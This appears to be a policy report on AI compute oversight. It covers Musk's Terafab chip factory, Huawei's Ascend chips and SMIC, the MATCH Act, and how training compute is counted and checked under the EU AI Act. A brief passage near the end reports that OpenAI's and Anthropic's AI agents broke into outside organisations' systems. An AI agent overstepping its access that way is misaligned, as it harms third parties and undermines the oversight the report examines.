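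The stated purpose is to secure compute for Tesla, SpaceX and SpaceXAI. SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing, quoted by Electrek (2026), describes a goal of "one terawatt of compute hardware each year". One type of chip would go into Tesla's vehicles and robots, and another into data centres that SpaceX wants to put in orbit.

SpaceX's contracts are much smaller than its plans. Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (2026), an investment analyst's reading of county, state and federal filings, found only one set of signed agreements as of July, with Grimes County. In return for lower county taxes, SpaceX has to invest at least $5 billion by the end of 2030 and create 1,800 jobs by the end of 2035. Investing 90% of the $5 billion is enough to comply. SpaceX can leave at any time on 30 days' notice, and leaving in 2026 would cost it little more than a $10 million payment that was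 due in August.

Intel and Tesla have promised even less. SpaceX told investors that it had agreed only to a "general framework" with Tesla, and that neither Tesla nor Intel had to stay in the project. Musk has said that Terafab will use Intel's 14A manufacturing process, but a SpaceX subsidiary did not include Intel in the list of participants it gave to the state of Texas. Tesla did hire Gary Jiang, who had spent 17 years in manufacturing at Intel, to direct the project.

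The subsidiary's tax applications also forecast the value of taxable property on the site for each year. The forecast starts at only $40 million for 2026 and $176 million for the following year, then jumps to $4.2 billion for 2028 and $10.7 billion a year later. Later phases peak between 2032 and 2037. Taxable value falls as equipment ages, so the forecast understates total spending, but it is a better guide to the company's timetable than the headline cost.

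### Whether Musk can build it

Musk's own schedule is faster. On 20 October he said the target for volume production at the main factory, at Gibbons Creek in Grimes County, was the third or fourth quarter of 2028. He called the date highly aspirational and said it had "big error bars", according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite*.

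Asked about Terafab in April, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said there were "no shortcuts" in the foundry business. In June he told shareholders that the plan would take a long time and wished Musk "good luck", according to Nikkei Asia's *TSMC “not afraid of competition” as CEO wishes Elon Musk good luck*. Wei is not impartial, because Terafab would compete with TSMC and Musk's companies are TSMC customers, but his estimates of how long a factory takes come from long experience. By those estimates, a factory started in mid-2026 would be finished between mid-2028 and mid-2029 and fully productive between mid-2029 and mid-2031. Musk's date is therefore near the early end of what TSMC could achieve with a process it already knew, and Terafab has never made a chip.

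Cape Fear Advisors identify three things the project lacks and can't easily replace: ASML's lithography machines, a manufacturing process and people who know how to run it. Intel is the likely source of the last two. The equipment may be the easiest to get, since Musk says ASML and other suppliers are speeding up their deliveries. According to Tom's Hardware's *Terafab will reportedly receive its first ASML EUV tool in mid-2027*, the first ASML machine could stand idle for some time while the builders finish an experimental facility.

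Terafab's long-term ambitions are harder to believe. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032* reports that the target includes 700,000 memory wafers a month. That memory output alone could rival Samsung's. *Musk's Terafab reportedly targets memory output on par with Samsung's DRAM capacity* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that suppliers and analysts doubt both the schedule and the demand.

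Even this plan doesn't seem to reach a terawatt a year. It leaves 300,000 wafers a month for everything except memory. If 10,000 logic wafers make about 175,000 GPUs, as in the earlier B200 example, 300,000 a month would make about 63 million GPUs a year. At 1.5 kilowatts each, including a share of the server, they would draw about 95 gigawatts, less than a tenth of a terawatt. Future chips may use more power per wafer, but probably not ten times as much.

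SpaceX doesn't expect Terafab to replace its suppliers. It said in its filing that it will keep buying a significant portion of its computing hardware from other companies, according to Tom's Hardware. SpaceXAI's next large training cluster is due to contain 440,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs. A regulator could therefore count most of SpaceXAI's training compute through Nvidia for the next few years, whatever happens with Terafab.

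### A factory under the developer's control

If Terafab did succeed, it would remove a checkpoint that every other American AI developer still faces. Google, Amazon and OpenAI can keep their chips off the market, but an outside foundry still sees each order in advance, and a government can tell it to refuse. At Terafab, Musk would control both the customer and the foundry. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, its amended listing prospectus, says he can elect a majority of the company's board.

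Terafab would also weaken checkpoints other than the foundry. It is meant to make memory as well, so sales by the three existing HBM makers might no longer reveal much about the chips of Musk's companies. The county agreement describes gas-fired power plants on the site, and the campus would operate off-grid, so no electricity company would have a record of its power use. The agreement also mentions AI facilities there to support manufacturing. SpaceX would launch the chips meant for orbit on its own rockets, and no inspector could visit the satellites carrying them.

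Some records would still exist. SpaceX needs permission from the Federal Communications Commission, the US communications regulator, for its satellites, and in January it filed plans for a million of them to serve as data centres. County and state tax filings would show roughly how much equipment was on the ground. Tesla and SpaceX have different shareholders, so large sales between them should appear in their accounts. But a regulator could not get the number of chips from any of these sources, and public access to some of them is uncertain. Grimes County has asked the Texas attorney general for permission to withhold its correspondence with SpaceX, Tesla and Intel.

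Musk might not end up running the factory alone. TSMC has discussed using some of Terafab's capacity on condition that it runs any factory involved. DIGITIMES's *Weekly news roundup* (2026) reported in November that Musk might reconsider control of the project. If TSMC or Intel operated the production lines, an outside company would again know how many wafers went through them.

### What the equipment makers would see

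Owning a factory moves a company's dependence further up the supply chain. Terafab can't make leading-edge chips without extreme-ultraviolet machines, which only ASML sells. ASML would know how many it had delivered, and that number limits how many chips Terafab can make.

If a machine processes 150 wafers an hour around the clock, it can perform 108,000 exposures in a 30-day month. If each logic wafer needs 20 exposures, that is enough for 5,400 finished wafers, or about 215,000 H100-equivalents at the yields in the B200 example. The real figures depend on the process, and machines stop for maintenance, but the calculation shows why a regulator should care about each delivery. Terafab would need more than 50 such machines to make 300,000 logic wafers a month, and ASML would almost certainly notice an order of that size.

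ASML's records would also give early warning. If the first machine arrives in mid-2027 and volume production starts in late 2028, a regulator would have more than a year to decide what to ask for. Other toolmakers would have similar information. Tesla has contacted Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron and Lam Research about equipment, according to TrendForce's *TSMC on Terafab* (2026).

Counting Terafab's machines would show only what it could make, because the same equipment can produce chips for robots or for AI training, and a factory can run at half its capacity. Suppliers of materials would know more about actual output, because a factory uses one blank silicon wafer for every wafer it processes. Terafab's backers are already courting materials companies in Japan and South Korea. Those companies' sales records for blank wafers would be the closest substitute for the count that TSMC keeps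 for everyone else, but a regulator would have to get the records from foreign companies and still would not know which wafers became AI accelerators.

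## Huawei's Ascend: a separate chip, factory and software chain

Huawei already has much of the independence that Musk wants from Terafab, though its chips are weaker. It designs the Ascend accelerators and writes their software, and SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes the dies, so no American or Taiwanese company can count the chips or refuse to make them. Huawei still depends on foreign chipmaking machines and, for now, on some foreign memory, which limits the quality and number of its chips.

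Chinese customers owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or roughly 1 million H100-equivalents, and their share had been falling, according to Epoch AI. During that year Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of compute, measured by the chips' rated speed. Nvidia's official exports had stopped after the US government tightened controls on the H20.

The 5% figure excludes smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Including Epoch AI's estimates of smuggled Nvidia chips would raise China's share to between 7% and 13%. At the top of that range, smuggled Nvidia chips would provide more compute than all other chips in the country combined, including Huawei's.

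### What SMIC can make

Huawei's main chip in 2026 is the Ascend 950, which has two logic dies of about 400 mm² each. The Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, had two of about 665 mm². Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies because larger dies are more likely to contain defects and SMIC's process is less mature than TSMC's. TSMC made many of the 910C's dies before the Sophgo affair ended that supply.

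The 950 performs about 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, half as many as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. At 4-bit precision, Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as the 950, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead to reach about 17.5 times in 2027.

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascends in one fast network, compared with 72 GPUs in an Nvidia rack. Huawei planned to ship a system of 8,192 by the end of 2026. In a network that large, distant chips share links, so the system's speed depends on how well the software keeps heavy traffic between neighbours. Huawei doesn't publish the bandwidth figures that would let outsiders judge this.

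SMIC's weakness comes from its lithography machines, which print circuits with light. The most advanced machines use extreme-ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, and the Dutch government has never let ASML sell one to China. SMIC uses older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines with a wavelength of 193 nm. One DUV exposure can print lines that repeat about every 80 nm, but the finest layers of a 7 nm chip repeat every 40 nm or less. SMIC therefore splits these layers into several exposures, a method called multipatterning. Each extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of misalignment.

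SMIC's newest process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. Epoch AI doesn't expect SMIC to get past the equivalent of 5 nm before the end of the decade. Huawei plans to compensate by stacking two layers of logic, but the first Ascend built this way is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia plans to stack denser dies. Tom's Hardware reported a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to packaged chip, while TSMC needs about three for similar processes.

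Even so, SMIC probably has enough wafer capacity. SemiAnalysis put its capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. About 140 of the Ascend 950's dies fit on a wafer, and each chip uses two. If half the dies work, a wafer yields 35 chips, so making a million chips a year takes about 2,400 wafers a month, or 4% of the 2026 capacity. Phone processors and other companies' AI chips use the same lines, but they would have to take up almost all the remaining capacity before a wafer shortage limited Huawei's output.

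### The memory shortage

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the tighter limit. US controls of December 2024 cut China off from the three main makers, but Chinese firms had stockpiled about 13 million stacks by the time the controls took effect. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is now increasing its production, but Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year* that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late November 2026. Huawei ships HBM in its chips without naming the company that makes it.

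Huawei designed around the HBM shortage by making two versions of the 950. The 950PR handles the first stage of answering a user, reading the prompt, which depends more on arithmetic than on memory speed. It probably uses a cheaper and slower memory similar to that in phones. Huawei keeps its HBM for the 950DT, which has 2.5 times the 950PR's memory bandwidth.

Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 production by calculating how many chips Huawei could make with the memory from each source. The last column of the table uses Epoch AI's conversion to H100-equivalents.

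| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Probably Chinese memory other than HBM | 750,000 | about 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | about 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | about 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | about 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

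The same method puts Nvidia's output for the year at 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei makes less than 4% as much compute. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, Huawei makes only 6% as much. Huawei's total of 1.5 million chips matches a Wall Street Journal report of the company's plans, but the split is much less certain. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figure highly speculative because it is based on unusual jumps in the revenue of two companies that distribute Samsung's memory.

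Foreign HBM accounts for more than 40% of the compute in the table, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, its output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as its Chinese suppliers provide in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, while Nvidia should make about 100 million in 2028.

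In September, Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters, while admitting that supply couldn't keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). It has also designed its own HBM, which it will describe at a chip conference in February 2027 (すまほん!!, 2026, *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計*). Even with a good design, Huawei would still need a factory that can stack memory in large numbers.

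### CANN and its bridges to PyTorch

CANN, which Huawei first released in 2018, is Ascend's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA. It includes a compiler, a library of ready-made kernels, and HCCL, which moves data between chips as Nvidia's NCCL does. Most developers use CANN through torch_npu, an add-on that translates PyTorch's standard operations into CANN kernels.

*Intern Lumina U2* (2026) describes a Chinese model that interprets and generates images and was trained, tested and served entirely on Ascend chips. Before loading the model, the program loads a torch_npu module that redirects every CUDA call, so the researchers didn't have to edit the word "cuda" anywhere in the model's files. They still had to adapt the code because Ascend lacked some operations, its kernels followed different conventions, and each chip had less memory.

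The redirection works well for ordinary models and badly for new ones. In *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, Yu (2026) described getting two versions of a DeepSeek model to run on 16 Ascend 910 chips. Yu needed twelve patches to the Ascend edition of vLLM, a popular program for serving models, and had to switch off several features meant to speed up the chips because those features caused crashes or wrong results. One bug silently corrupted the model's output only when the model was split into successive stages on different chips. Under heavy load, hardware errors sometimes killed the program, so Yu needed a separate monitor to restart it.

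The image-reading model eventually scored at least as well as a reference version on standard tests, so the port was correct. Yu blames the trouble on combinations of features that are routine on CUDA but that nobody had tried on Ascend.

Huawei is making CANN easier to adopt. It has published the source code of many components and is connecting Ascend to Triton as well as PyTorch. The Ascend 950 can also run programs written as thousands of parallel threads, the style that CUDA uses. Earlier Ascend chips applied each instruction to a whole block of numbers, so a CUDA kernel needed much more rewriting.

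### Running models on Ascend

Developers have had much more success running models on Ascend than training them, partly because the speed of a running model often depends on how fast the chips get data from memory, where Huawei is less far behind. Training requires more arithmetic and constant data exchange among thousands of chips.

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 models in April 2026, and Huawei said its chips offered "full support" for them, as Gordon (2026) reported in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*. V4 is a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only a small part of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek's engineers wrote a faster way to spread this computation across chips and tested it on both Nvidia and Ascend hardware. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a speedup of 1.5 to 1.73 times for ordinary use. DeepSeek published only the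 CUDA version of the code.

According to a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in July that the company had about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, found that ratio reasonable for running models, where one Nvidia chip does the work of three to five Ascends. For training frontier models, one Nvidia chip does the work of eight to ten. Cunningham estimates that the 16,000 chips, running mostly the smaller V4 model, could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day. DeepSeek's paid services need perhaps 3 to 10 trillion, so the chips could probably handle that demand.

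### Training on Ascend

In the best-known attempt to train a model on Ascend, DeepSeek could not complete a successful run for its R2 model, even with Huawei engineers on site, the Financial Times reported in 2025. The newspaper's sources blamed unstable hardware, slow connections between chips and poor software. According to The Decoder's summary, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training, kept the Ascends for running models, and missed its planned May launch.

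Chinese developers have done better since then, but "training" can refer to different stages. Pre-training, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens of text, is the most expensive. Post-training adapts the pre-trained model and includes reinforcement learning, which is mostly inference and so suits Ascend fairly well. Reuters reported that V4 was trained partly on Ascend chips, but no public evidence shows that they were used for pre-training.

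There is good evidence that Ascend chips can be used for large-scale post-training. A team that included Huawei further trained all 1.6 trillion parameters of V4-Pro, the larger V4 model, on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. This was harder than reinforcement learning, because the chips had to calculate and share changes to the whole model at every step. The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute's *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), the team's technical report, states that the chips reached only 11.67% of their peak speed with the published recipe. Reaching 34.22% required the team to reorganise the work and rewrite the slowest kernels, with help from an AI agent.

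The team also found that communication took 52% of the chips' working time. V4's unusual attention mechanism, which uses only selected parts of the text, took about a quarter of the rest, because its kernels spent most of their time moving data while the arithmetic units sat idle. A model designed for Nvidia's chips can therefore run far below Ascend's full speed even if no one has made a mistake.

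The largest known pre-training run on Chinese chips came from Meituan, best known for food delivery. In June 2026, Meituan said it had trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators without having to go back to an earlier saved version. The run used more than 35 trillion tokens, and about 48 billion parameters were active for each token.

Training compute = 6 × active parameters × tokens = 6 × (48 × 10⁹) × (35 × 10¹²) ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP

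Meituan hasn't named the chips, but it said each had less memory than Nvidia's 80 GB H800. That rules out the 910C and 950 and suggests Meituan used the older Ascend 910B, which has 64 GB, or something similar. Cunningham estimates that training took about 33 days if the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed, a figure Huawei has reported for another large run. Meituan didn't publish the actual training time, the utilisation or the time it lost to failures.

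LongCat is strong evidence that Chinese developers can pre-train a large model without Nvidia chips or CUDA, but weaker evidence that they can do it without TSMC, because Meituan's cluster may contain some of the TSMC dies that Huawei got through Sophgo. Cunningham's sources place LongCat well below the leading models, and DeepSeek and Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, still seem to reserve Nvidia chips for their most important runs.

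The 950DT might narrow this gap. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of them could pre-train a model the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which needed perhaps 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, in about 49 days. The estimate ranges from 33 to 146 days because nobody knows how often such a cluster would fail. The same number of Nvidia's GB300 chips could theoretically finish in five days. Fifty thousand is about a sixth of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

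### Do export controls build a rival?

Critics of export controls argue that denying Nvidia's chips to China pushes its developers onto Huawei's. Epoch AI describes how this could work. Nvidia's software is good partly because the leading AI laboratories push it to its limits and report what breaks. If Chinese laboratories can't get enough Nvidia chips, they will do the same for CANN, and Huawei will learn early what new models need from its next chip. Better Ascends would then attract more developers. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said the company's market share in China fell to zero. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported in June that Huawei and its smaller rival Cambricon were set to dominate sales for AI servers.

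This shift leaves those overseeing compute with less information, because neither Nvidia's location software nor TSMC's reporting duties extend to Huawei and SMIC. If Huawei began to export Ascends in large numbers, customers in other countries could avoid Western checks too.

Supporters of the controls answer that a rival is a problem only if it can make enough chips. By Epoch AI's figures Huawei can't, in large part because the controls restrict its access to memory and SMIC's access to lithography equipment. Supporters also doubt that selling Nvidia chips would undo the shift, and recent events strengthen their case. The Chinese government wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, and Nvidia has stopped selling the H200s that Washington licensed, Faisal reports.

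Evidence from 2026 supports parts of both arguments. The move from the failed R2 run to LongCat and the V4-Pro work suggests that Chinese developers are quickly learning to use Ascend. But Epoch AI still puts CANN years behind CUDA, and Chinese laboratories choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it. The manufacturing argument is much stronger for total compute, at least until 2030.

Huawei's output still matters for oversight because a small share of the world's compute can train large models. A tenth of its 2026 output is 88,000 H100-equivalents, which at 30% of peak speed could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in less than five days. A Chinese stack that produces 4% as much compute as Nvidia is acceptable to a government that only wants American companies to stay ahead, but not to a regulator who wants to know about every large training run.

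Outsiders will probably find Huawei harder to track as its supply chain becomes more Chinese. Epoch AI could estimate the 2025 and 2026 Ascend totals partly because TechInsights found foreign parts inside the chips and analysts could trace them to TSMC and Samsung. SMIC and CXMT are publicly listed, so their accounts can replace some of this evidence, but they don't show how many Ascends contain their products. Beijing could demand exact numbers from Huawei, SMIC and CXMT. Foreign governments would need its consent to get them, most likely under an agreement that also allowed inspections.

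### The MATCH Act

The US government's remaining power over this chain comes from the factories' reliance on foreign equipment. SMIC's DUV machines come largely from ASML, and other important tools come from American and Japanese companies. The MATCH Act, one of the three chip bills that congressional leaders want to attach to the defence bill, would restrict sales of such equipment to China and the servicing of machines already there.

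The Act is aimed at allies as much as at China, and would give allied governments 150 days to match American controls. *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) reports that foreign companies would otherwise face compliance penalties and limits on their access to the American market. The bill's main sponsor, Senator Pete Ricketts, says that keeping advanced equipment out of China is necessary to stop it from developing its own chip industry.

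Restricting servicing matters because a sales ban doesn't affect machines that SMIC already owns. Lithography machines lose accuracy without spare parts, software and regular adjustment by specialists. The effect of a servicing ban would be gradual, since SMIC could train its own engineers and strip parts from some machines to keep others running. Negotiators have already softened this part of the bill. Faisal reports that ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China, whereas an earlier version banned servicing them outright.

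European governments object to how the controls would be imposed. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree export controls through consultation, and the Dutch government considers the bill an unacceptable extension of American law. China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's sales, and JP Morgan estimates that the controls could cut the company's 2028 revenue by 10%. In July, China's embassy in Washington denounced the bills as "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). European objections matter more to the outcome than China's because SMIC would find ASML's machines the hardest to replace.

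The Act would do little to worsen Huawei's immediate shortage if it only slowed SMIC, which has spare wafers. It would have more effect if the final text also covered memory makers, because CXMT needs DUV machines to expand its HBM production. The Act might also miss some die-stacking tools, since Epoch AI found that US controls don't explicitly cover much of that equipment. China already has large packaging companies, and stacking is Huawei's main hope of catching up after 2030.

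The Act also involves a trade-off like the one in the US foundry rule. ASML's engineers are among the few foreigners who can see how many machines SMIC runs and how heavily it uses them. A complete ban on servicing would slow SMIC but end their access. Requiring permission for servicing would let the US government allow some visits and ask for reports in return, though SMIC might then bar the engineers itself. Chinese toolmakers would gain customers either way, but Epoch AI doesn't expect them to produce advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

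## Counting training compute under the EU AI Act when chips differ

Foreign governments struggle to count Huawei's chips, but a regulator could ask each developer how much compute it used to train a model. The EU's AI Act takes this approach, and it covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is headquartered. The value of this approach depends on whether anyone else can check the developer's figure.

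### The presumption and the duty to notify

Under Article 51 of the Act, a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it is as capable as the most advanced models. Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act presumes a model is this capable once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. The European Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but it was still 10²⁵ in the consolidated text of July 2026.

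Under Article 52, a developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after a model reaches the threshold or the developer learns that it will. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should estimate total training compute before the main pre-training run starts, because they set compute aside well in advance. The notification must give the total to two significant figures and explain how the developer estimated it. The guidelines don't bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

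A developer can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced despite its training compute, but it has to prove this. It can't avoid the duties by arguing that its safeguards make an advanced model safe. The Commission can classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, and it can fine a developer that fails to notify it when required.

The training compute total includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100. Compute used to generate this data on inference chips such as OpenAI's Jalapeño therefore counts too.

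Developers can leave out the compute used for safety tests, failed experiments and research that only added to their staff's knowledge. They can also leave out the compute that trained a larger "parent" model when a new model is trained to imitate it, a method called distillation. A small model can therefore be very capable for its declared compute if it was distilled from a model trained with much more.

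### Two ways to count one run

The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. It describes two, one that starts from the chips and one that starts from the model. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, is a good test of both because Meta published nearly all the numbers they need.

The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation, the average share of peak speed they achieved. Meta reported 30.84 million hours of H100 time for the model, or 1.11 × 10¹¹ seconds. An H100's peak speed is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, and Meta reported utilisation of about 40%.

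Training compute = chip-seconds × peak speed × utilisation = (1.11 × 10¹¹) × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The architecture method needs only the number of parameters and the number of tokens in the training run. For each token, a model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Computing how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more, for a total of about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens.

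Training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The hardware figure is about 16% higher. One likely reason is that chip time includes work the architecture formula doesn't count, such as recomputing intermediate results to save memory. The Commission lets developers leave that work out. Both figures are well above the threshold, so the gap makes no legal difference.

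Each method can produce large errors. The Commission offers the architecture formula for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Meituan's LongCat 2.0 uses only some of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, and putting all of them into the formula would give 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP instead of about 10²⁵. The formula also omits the compute used to generate synthetic data, which the developer has to add. If a model the size of Llama 3.1 generated 5 trillion tokens for its own training, it would use another 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a tenth of the original total.

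The usual mistake with the hardware method is to use the wrong measure of utilisation. Nvidia's standard monitoring tool shows the share of time in which a GPU was running any program, which can be close to 100% while most of the arithmetic units are idle. A developer that put 95% into the formula for Llama 3.1 would get 10²⁶ FLOP, more than twice the correct figure.

Engineers often calculate utilisation by dividing the architecture-based estimate of the operations the model needed by the number the chips could have done at full speed in the same time. A hardware-based estimate that uses this utilisation figure can't confirm the architecture-based estimate, because it is derived from that estimate.

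The 30% margin matters only near the threshold. A developer whose true figure was almost 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP could report just under 10²⁵ and so not have to notify. LongCat would fall in this range if Meituan offered it in the EU.

### TPUs, Trainium and mixed clusters

Suppose Google trained a model the size of Llama 3.1 on 20,000 TPUv7 chips over 24 days, and disclosed only the number of chips and the time. To estimate the training compute, an outsider would have to choose a peak speed, because a TPUv7 performs about 2.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision and twice as many at 8-bit. Google's headline figure for the chip is the 8-bit speed, but the Commission's worked example for the H100 uses the 16-bit speed.

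The outsider would also have to guess the utilisation. The table shows the results for three plausible guesses.

| Assumed utilisation | Using the 16-bit peak | Using the 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 40% | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 7.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 50% | 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The highest estimate is five times the lowest. Google would not have this uncertainty, because it would know which number format it had used and could measure utilisation against that format's peak. If the chips reached 40% of their 16-bit peak, they also reached 20% of their 8-bit peak, and both calculations give 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

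The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic still uses the same number of FLOP to train the same model, but can finish in about half the time. US export rules use total processing performance (TPP), which adjusts for precision. A regulator who converted between the two measures without adjusting for precision could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

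Utilisation is the harder number to estimate for custom chips. Many developers have trained large models on H100s, and several have published the utilisation they achieved. Much less is public about TPUs and Trainium, and utilisation can change a lot as engineers adapt a model to a chip. For the V4-Pro work on Ascend, an outsider who assumed the team's utilisation before its improvements would have calculated only a third of the actual compute.

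Developers such as Anthropic, which uses several chip families, have to add up the compute from each. For mixed hardware, the Commission suggests using an average peak speed, weighted by the number of chips of each type. The resulting total can be misleading if the faster chips are also used more heavily.

Suppose a developer uses 10,000 TPUv7 chips at 50% of their 16-bit peak for eight days. Over the same period, 30,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, each with a peak of about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, generate training data at 25% of peak. The TPUs perform 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the Trainium chips 3.4 × 10²⁴, for a total of 1.13 × 10²⁵. If the developer instead averages the peak speeds and the utilisation over all 40,000 chips, it gets 9.2 × 10²⁴, which is below the 10²⁵ threshold but still within the Commission's 30% margin. The Commission could easily prevent this error by requiring developers to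 calculate each chip family separately.

### Who can check the figure

A developer that rents its chips leaves a second record with the cloud company. If Meta had rented its H100s, the invoices would show 30.84 million GPU-hours. Multiplying those hours by the H100's published peak speed gives an upper limit of 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the run. The invoices wouldn't show how busy the chips were or whether they spent some of the time on another model.

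This ceiling makes it difficult to lie about compute by a large margin. To bring Llama 3.1 under the threshold, Meta would have had to claim that it used only 4.1 trillion tokens and that its H100s ran at 9% of their peak speed. Other developers' published results would make the 9% figure implausible. The same claim about a new custom chip would be harder to dismiss, because only the chip's designer knows what percentage of peak speed it normally reaches.

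A developer that trains on its own chips gets no invoice for their time, so only its internal logs show how many hours a particular model took. Rented chips are easier to check because they leave invoices, but the law partly offsets this advantage. Article 91 lets the Commission demand information from a model's provider, meaning the company that develops it and puts it on the market. The article doesn't mention cloud companies, so the Commission could ask OpenAI for its invoices from Microsoft but couldn't use the article to ask Microsoft for its copies. Google is both the provider and the owner of the chips, so a single demand could cover its training logs and its chip inventory.

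The uncertainty matters less for runs far above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Frontier developers can now exceed it by so much that even a fivefold error wouldn't change how the Commission classifies their models. For example, the research compute that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could have repeated the whole Llama 3.1 run in about thirty hours. The threshold is therefore a fairly reliable way to identify the companies with extra duties, but a poor way to measure how much compute they have, since the declaration covers one model at a time and leaves out most research.

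### What the Commission has done with its powers

The duties on developers began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and information, evaluate models, order a developer to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the EU, and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a developer for a false, incomplete or misleading answer to a demand for information, which gives developers a reason to be careful with compute figures.

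Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model when it has insufficient information, and it can appoint independent experts and ask for source code. An expert with enough access could count the parameters, which could help with the architecture method. The number of tokens would still have to come from the developer's records.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has already used its power to demand information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the requests went to more than 30 providers, mostly companies that weren't already talking informally to the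 Office. The questions covered safety, security, copyright and transparency.

OpenAI and Anthropic later received requests as well, after their AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems during the summer. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to Constantin's (2026) account of Euronews' reporting, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In November the Commission asked both for more information, including the number of incidents and the changes they had made to their security.

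Officials have not publicly described any questions about training compute. The Commission seems either to have accepted the developers' figures or to have had more urgent questions. That is understandable because nobody doubts that the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic are above the threshold. But it means the Commission has not yet publicly tested its ability to check a developer's declaration.

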